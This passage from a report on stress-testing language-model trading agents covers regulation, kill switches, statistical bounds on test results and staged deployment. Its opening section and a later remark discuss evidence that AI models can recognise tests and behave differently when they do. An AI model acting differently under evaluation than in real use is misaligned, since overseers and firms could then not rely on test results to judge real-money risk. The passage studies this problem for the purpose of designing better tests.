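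### Would an agent behave the same way with real money?

A fixed rule given the same numbers does the same thing in a simulation as in a live market, but a language model might not, because it may infer from its inputs that the money isn't real. Outside finance, researchers have found that language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. A trading agent that recognises a simulated crash might keep to its limits more carefully than it would in a real one, or it might take more risk because nobody can lose anything.

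Generated markets contain many clues that they are not real. In FORESIGHT-9, each asset's daily trading volume stops changing once the scenario begins, and every day opens at exactly the previous day's closing price. Testers hide company names to stop a model from using memorised history, but the model can also infer from the missing names that it is not managing an ordinary trading account.

FORESIGHT-9, *TraderBench* and *FinPersona-Bench* did not measure whether the agents recognised the simulation. Safder and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on this question, though they designed it to test whether adding any text at all would change an agent's behaviour. They attached a supposedly neutral notice to each day's data. The notice told the agent that the simulation was for research and that all portfolio values were hypothetical.

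| Profile of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Distance from target cash share | Distance with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-seeking | 18.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Balanced | 40.9 points | 45.4 points |
| Cautious | 90.3 points | 95.0 points |

All three agents moved further from their targets, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant. The cautious agent's average cash share fell from about 10% to 5%. Being told that the money was hypothetical may have made it less careful, but other added text might have had the same effect. The agent may also have assumed from the start that it was in a simulation. This is weak evidence from one model in one market, with no comparison with real money.

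A direct experiment would repeatedly give the same agent identical prices and account data, randomly tell it that the account is live or simulated, and compare its orders. Even then, the agent might not treat the account as described. Testers can reduce this problem by using inputs captured from live trading, which contain no signs of an artificial market.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrency with customers' money for 21 days, and a second group of more than 500 agents that traded crypto futures. The researchers then gave 416 captured situations to several leading models. They found no detectable difference in decision quality between models, but some model families chose much more consistently than others. The study compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether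 any of them trades differently when the money is real.

In live trading, agents often let profitable positions turn into losses, a habit that a stress test could look for. About 43% of positions were at least 3% in profit at some point within a day, yet nearly half of those closed at a loss. A simple mechanical rule for closing positions would have added 0.39% per position on average.

Some faults appear only when an agent runs for a long time and pays for its trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes how an agent can invent a rule for dividing its money, store it in memory and pay fees each time it applies the rule. A simulation can reproduce this fault only if it charges fees and lets the agent keep its memory between decisions. Yan and colleagues charged no fees, and the basic agent in Safder and colleagues' tests had no memory.

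## What do regulators require, and what does a passed test show?

EU and British rules require trading firms to test an algorithm before deploying it and to check that it copes with stressed markets, but the firms choose the scenarios themselves. The main US rule covers the limits brokers apply to orders. None of these rules requires generated scenarios or an adversary, so a firm can probably comply by replaying old crashes.

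### The European and British rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, sets out the EU's testing duties. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the British version. A revision on 23 October 2025 changed Article 9, on firms' annual self-assessment, but not the testing articles.

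| Article | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Test an algorithm before deployment or a substantial update, including how it behaves in stressed markets |
| 6 | Check that it works with the exchange's matching system and data |
| 7 | Keep the tests separate from live trading systems |
| 8 | Set limits beforehand on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues |
| 10 | Test once a year with twice the highest message and trade volumes of the past six months |
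| 12 | Be able to cancel all waiting orders immediately |
| 15 | Block orders with extreme prices or sizes, and switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| 16 | Monitor trading in real time |

Article 5 is the most demanding of the testing articles. The firm's testing method has to ensure that the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". Replay can't test the second requirement. A reactive simulator could, but the regulation doesn't mention one. None of these articles specifies how far prices have to fall, or how thin the order book has to be, before a market counts as stressed.

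The numerical requirement in Article 10 mostly concerns capacity. A firm has to test its systems with twice its highest number of messages from the past six months. If it counts by the day and its busiest day had 10 million messages, it has to test with 20 million, or about 650 a second over a trading day of eight and a half hours. The article doesn't say whether to count by the day or by the second, so a firm that counts by the day could pass with software that freezes when 5,000 messages arrive in one second of a crash. The doubled messages could also come from a calm day. The article also requires more generally that systems withstand "market stresses", but lets each firm design that test.

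The only "adverse scenarios" the regulation lists are in Article 14, on business continuity. They are losses of systems, staff, offices, suppliers or data.

These duties fall on investment firms, so a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account doesn't have to test it under this regulation. Most of Article 5 also applies only to algorithms that lead to order execution, not to software that just recommends trades.

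The phrase "substantial update" will be hard to apply to language-model agents. If a firm rents a model from an AI company, the model may change without the firm knowing, even though the firm's own code stays the same. A cautious firm would treat any new model version as a substantial update and test again.

### The US market access rule

In the United States, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders to an exchange. A broker must have automatic checks that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it seems to duplicate an earlier order. The broker must directly control these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

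The rule doesn't require anyone to test the algorithm that produced the order. That makes it easy to apply to AI agents, because a size limit works the same way whether a person, a fixed trading formula or a language model decided to trade. But an agent can lose a lot through ordinary-sized orders before it reaches a credit limit. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a firm's controls work, since Knight Capital broke it in 2012.

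### What British firms do in practice

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were following the British rules. It found that some firms tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past periods of stress, and some on both. The review doesn't give the number in each group or describe how the invented scenarios were built.

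The best firms ran simulations frequently, not only when they changed an algorithm, and quickly added new market crises to their test data. At other firms, the simulations "lacked sophistication" or didn't seem to cover a wide range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations, and some didn't have a good understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithms. Some firms looked for misconduct such as market manipulation mainly after trading, although they could have looked for it during testing.

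The FCA was happier with firms' order controls, which it found adequate at all ten firms. It also found that firms introduced algorithms slowly, in some cases starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. It gave every firm individual feedback. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) disclosed that it also asked two firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they are making progress.

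The review created no new requirements. It was based on firms' documents, data and meetings, so it describes how firms say they test but doesn't measure how many dangerous algorithms those tests would catch.

### The Bank of England's simulations

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Reuters covered the letter in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) when the committee published it on 16 April.

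In the letter, the Bank says it is working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when trading agents might herd, or all trade the same way, and make a sell-off worse. It doesn't commit to testing the agents that firms use. Much of the other work in the letter has little to do with testing trading agents. The Bank is using scenarios to study how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and is adding AI scenarios to tests of cyber defences.

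The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the herding project, *Project Logos* (2026), on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the project, language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to a BIS summary sheet, the researchers will compare these agents with rule-based ones, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and see whether they amplify stress. The researchers will also test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. They plan to publish a report on the simulation and how the agents behaved.

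Logos could fill a gap in firms' own tests. A firm can test its own agent but doesn't have its competitors' agents, and academic simulations suggest that individually sensible agents can cause harm when they interact. The central banks don't have those agents either, so their results will depend on how closely the simulated portfolio managers resemble real ones.

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She suggested that the simulations could explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Most firms would probably include such goals only if a rule required it, because an agent that holds back from selling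 in a crash helps the market but may lose more money for its owner.

Breeden also said that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents, and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank has already run multi-round stress exercises, in which financial firms learn how others reacted and then respond again. A similar exercise could use the firms' trading agents, although Breeden didn't propose one.

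Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in a 2024 speech whether AI could harm financial stability (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). According to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, he wanted firms to train and test trading AI extensively in "multi-agent sandbox environments" (artificial markets with many agents). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

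Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech the Bank of England lists as "Principals and Agents". Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that firms still made limited use of AI agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also gives figures from an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Among financial firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had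 agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents in finance, so the shares for trading alone could be quite different.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets through n independent scenarios without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

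If an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every run. If the agent fails a few runs, the bound is higher.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 1,000 runs | Upper bound after 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.26% |
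| 10 | 1.7% | 0.57% |

In the hypothetical stress test at the start, the developer allowed ten failures in 1,000 runs. An agent that only just passed could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on what each scenario represents. If each is a typical trading day, it allows one failure every 1,000 trading days, or about every four years. If each is the kind of crash that happens every five years, it allows one failure every 5,000 years.

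The scenarios also have to be independent. A tester might produce 3,000 scenarios by making 30 slight variations of each of 100 crashes. If the agent behaves the same way in all 30 variations of each crash, the test counts as only 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3%.

Testing many versions of an agent also weakens the evidence from a pass, as it does in backtesting. If a developer tests each of 20 versions on its own set of 3,000 scenarios, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one version passes all its scenarios is 64%.

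The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in real use. In her June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some AI models don't.

### When the generator has the wrong frequencies

The bound applies to the market the generator simulates. Suppose an agent fails whenever buyers disappear faster than it can sell, and never otherwise. This happens on 1% of days in the real market, but on only 0.01% of generated days because the generator was trained on a calmer period.

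The chance that 3,000 generated days include none of these conditions is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.74

So the agent has a 74% chance of a clean record. If it gets one, its developer would conclude that it fails on at most 0.1% of days, a tenth of the true rate. If the bad days are independent, the agent has a 92% chance of failing within its first 250 days of real trading.

| Generator's frequency of the bad conditions | Chance that 3,000 runs miss them all |
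|---|---|
| 1% (the real frequency) | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| never | 100% |

In this example, 30,000 runs would give the tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the tester has no way of knowing how many runs are needed, and additional runs won't reveal the failure if the generator can't produce the conditions for it.

A better solution is to divide markets into, say, calm, volatile and illiquid days and run 1,000 scenarios of each, so that the result doesn't depend on how often the generator produces each kind. If the agent never fails, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%, whatever the real mix of days. If the overall rate were higher than that, the rate in at least one of the three conditions would be too, and the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 runs in that condition.

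This only works for conditions on the tester's list. If u is the share of real days that the list leaves out, and the agent might fail on all of them, the bound becomes

0.3% × (1 − u) + u

If u is 0.5%, the bound is 0.8%, and most of it comes from days with untested conditions. Running a million scenarios of each listed condition would lower the bound only to about 0.5%. The tester also has to guess u, because no data set contains the conditions that everyone overlooked.

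The generated days within each condition also have to be realistic, including in how they respond to the agent's orders.

### Several tests that miss the same thing

The obvious response to these problems is to use several kinds of test. Replaying historical data exposes the agent to real crashes, and a generator adds variety. An agent-based simulation adds traders that withdraw or sell together, and an adversary can find conditions that random runs would rarely reach.

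How much a second or third test helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of three tests misses 30% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of faults get past all three:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Now suppose that 20% of all faults appear only in a type of crisis that none of the tests contains. Each test also misses one in eight of the remaining faults, so its total is still 30%. The share that gets past all three is then

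0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)³ = 0.202

The second and third tests reduce the share of missed faults from 30% to 20%, while a developer who assumed the tests were independent might have expected 2.7%. Three generators trained on the same ten years of prices would probably be closer to this case than to independence. A simulation with hand-written rules is more likely to miss different faults than another generator trained on those prices.

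Adding tests also means rejecting more safe agents. If each test wrongly fails a safe agent 10% of the time, and these errors are independent, about 27% of safe agents will fail at least one of three tests. Simulators that exaggerate market impact could push this figure much higher for agents that place large orders. A developer who then drops the failed test because the simulator was unrealistic is again choosing the result. It would be better to decide before testing what evidence would count against the simulator.

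### Order limits and kill switches

Limits on orders are useful because they cap some losses without anyone having to predict what will cause them. The largest amount an agent can trade before someone stops it is

amount traded = largest order × orders per minute × minutes until the agent stops

Suppose an agent manages $1 million and can send 20 orders a minute of up to $10,000 each. If it malfunctions and someone stops it after three minutes, it can trade at most $600,000. If its prices are 5% worse than they should be, it loses up to $30,000. If nobody stops it for 45 minutes, which is how long Knight's router ran, it can trade $9 million and lose $450,000. Stopping the agent sooner may therefore reduce losses more than testing it on another thousand scenarios.

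An automatic stop helps here, since people may be slow to notice a problem. The throttle in Article 15 of the FCA's text disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, and the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

These limits cap what the agent can lose by sending orders, but not what it can lose when its existing holdings fall in value. If the agent has put the whole $1 million into shares and they open 20% lower the next morning, it loses $200,000 without sending an order. The firm needs a limit on positions to reduce that risk.

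Limits can also stop an agent from selling quickly enough in a crash. At $200,000 a minute, it would need five minutes to sell everything, and most of the fall in the 2010 flash crash took about that long. A looser limit would let the agent sell faster, but it would also push the price down more and allow more damage if the agent malfunctioned. A generated crash is a good way to test several limits and compare the losses.

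The right limit also depends on how deep the order book is, and Article 15 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. A tester can thin the simulated book and check whether the limits tighten.

The kill switch described in Article 12 cancels the orders still waiting at the exchange, but it doesn't sell anything the agent has already bought. If the agent had completed only one side of a balanced trade when someone pressed the switch, the firm is left with a risky position and no agent managing it. A useful drill is to press the switch at a random minute in each of 100 simulated crashes, have a person close the remaining positions, and record how long that takes and what it costs.

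Kill switches could also make a crisis worse if many firms used them at the same time. When a market maker's agent stops, its buy orders disappear, which may push prices down far enough to trigger another firm's switch. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, but a firm that tests only its own shutdown can't tell what would happen if ten competitors shut down in the same minute. Project Logos or a similar simulation could test this.

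Each stress test is worth running with and without the limits. A large difference between the results means the agent's safety depends on the limits working.

### Increasing the money in stages

The last safeguard is to start with little money and add more as the agent builds a track record. In live trading, unusual conditions occur at their true frequency, which corrects the generator's most serious error in the worked example.

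In this example, the same agent has passed 3,000 generated days but fails whenever buyers disappear. Its developer gives it $10,000 for the first 60 trading days, $100,000 for the next 120 and $1 million after that, and withdraws it at the first failure. Each failure costs 40% of the account. The table assumes that buyers disappear on 1% of days and that these days are independent of one another.

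| Stage | Money in the account | Chance that the agent has failed by the end of the stage | Upper bound on its daily failure rate if it has not | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | $10,000 | 45% | 4.9% | $4,000 |
| Days 61–180 | $100,000 | 84% | 1.7% | $40,000 |
| Days 181–430 | $1 million | 99% | 0.7% | $400,000 |

The generated test had a 74% chance of missing the fault, but live trading has an 84% chance of revealing it before the agent has $1 million to trade. The first failure costs about $83,000 on average, compared with $400,000 if the agent had started with the full $1 million.

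However, bad days in real markets tend to cluster, which makes staging less effective. Suppose the same 1% of days arrive in spells of ten, so that a new spell begins about once every 1,000 days. The chance of meeting a bad day in the first 180 days drops from 84% to about 17%, so the agent would usually reach full size without having traded in the conditions that break it. Staging is therefore best at finding faults that show up fairly often, and testing an agent against rare crises still requires an artificial market.

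Another weakness is that an agent with $10,000 hardly moves prices. Under the square-root law, orders 100 times as large have ten times the impact, so an agent whose orders move the price by half a basis point in the first stage would move it by five basis points in the third. The developer can learn little about that larger impact from clean days in the first stage. Smaller steps, such as doubling the account each time, would help, but it would take seven doublings to get from $10,000 past $1 million, and each would need enough days to be informative.

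The live stages can also help the developer improve the simulator. For every real order, the developer can record the simulator's predicted cost and the actual cost. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, the developer can correct the simulator and repeat the stress test before giving the agent more money. This check is more reliable for larger orders, because the impact of a small order is hard to separate from ordinary price movements.

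Changing the agent restarts the count, and the full schedule takes 430 trading days, or about 20 months. An AI company may well replace a language model sooner than that, leaving the developer to choose between an old model with a long record and a newer one with none. At the firms in the FCA's review, even well-established algorithms often went through the same checks as new ones before entering a new market. A new model needs at least those checks, even in a market where its predecessor already traded.
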